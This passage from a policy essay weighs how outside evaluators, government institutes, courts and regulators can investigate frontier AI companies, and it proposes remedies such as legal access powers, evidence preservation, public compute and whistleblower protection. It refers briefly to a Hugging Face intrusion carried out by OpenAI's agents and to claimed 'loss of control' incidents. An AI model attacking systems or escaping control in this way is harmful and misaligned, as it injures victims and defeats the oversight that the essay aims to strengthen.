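Wilson accused the physicists who advised on missile defence of representing the laboratories and contractors that depended on military research. An AI researcher who assesses their own employer's product has a more direct conflict of interest.

Outside evaluators can speak more freely, but only about what they have seen, and they need companies to invite them back. METR refuses payment for its assessments, which removes one form of pressure. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which suggests it values its independence. But Goodfire will mostly be helping OpenAI fix problems, which is closer to consulting than auditing.

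Government testers do not depend on a company for their salaries, and they may have secret intelligence about weapons or foreign hackers that no company has. But AISI and CAISI still need an agreement to see an unreleased model, and a government that wants its companies to beat foreign rivals also has reason to prefer favorable test results. The EU's AI Office can require access, but it has had its enforcement powers for only a few months.

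In the Hugging Face case, the victim detected the intrusion, the company identified its own model and admitted the missed warnings, and the outside investigators corrected the account of what the agents were trying to do. None of these groups could have replaced the others, so a government that relied on only one would have understood the incident poorly.

### Possible remedies

Legal powers of access would do most to change this, because a company could no longer choose its examiner or set the questions. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank cannot pick its examiners or end the arrangement.

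One LessWrong commenter preferred the American air accident investigators as a model. They have a legal right to the wreckage and the records, and they let the manufacturer's engineers help gather facts, but they write the conclusions themselves. For AI, such a system would also need to require companies to preserve evidence, including the AI model. METR proposed in July that companies keep systematic logs of incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers.

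Forcing companies to share information has drawbacks. OpenAI's staff answered METR's questions openly, and they might have been more guarded if a fine had depended on their answers. A regulator would also need staff who can understand the information, and any leak could help criminals or foreign governments. Voluntary access can continue for routine assessments, but after a serious incident a government has a strong reason to demand the company's records.

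Governments can also seek information through the courts. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general claimed that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI may now have to hand over internal documents that no evaluator has seen. But a lawsuit comes after the harm and can take years, and the parties may settle before the public learns much.

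Publicly funded computing would help investigators avoid relying on a company's own model to analyse its records. METR analysed OpenAI's records using OpenAI's model and free credits from the company. With $400,000 of public money and permission to move the data, it could have used another company's model, which would have reduced the risk that the model doing the analysis shared the faults of the agents under investigation. Public computers also let university researchers study models whose weights anyone can download, but they do not provide access to models that companies keep private.

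Protecting whistleblowers costs governments little and brings them information that nobody thought to ask for. Since January 2026, California has banned large AI developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. The law does not mention outside evaluators working inside the company, so an employee who speaks frankly to METR or Apollo may have less protection than one who writes to the attorney general. Legislators could extend the law to cover reports to accredited evaluators.

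Governments could also pay companies to lend them specialists for a year or two. A small institute would gain people who know how frontier models are built, without having to match their salaries permanently. But the specialists would expect to return to their employers and would find it hard to criticize them harshly. A government could require the specialists to give up their shares and work only on other companies' models, but those companies would then have to open their systems to a competitor's employee.
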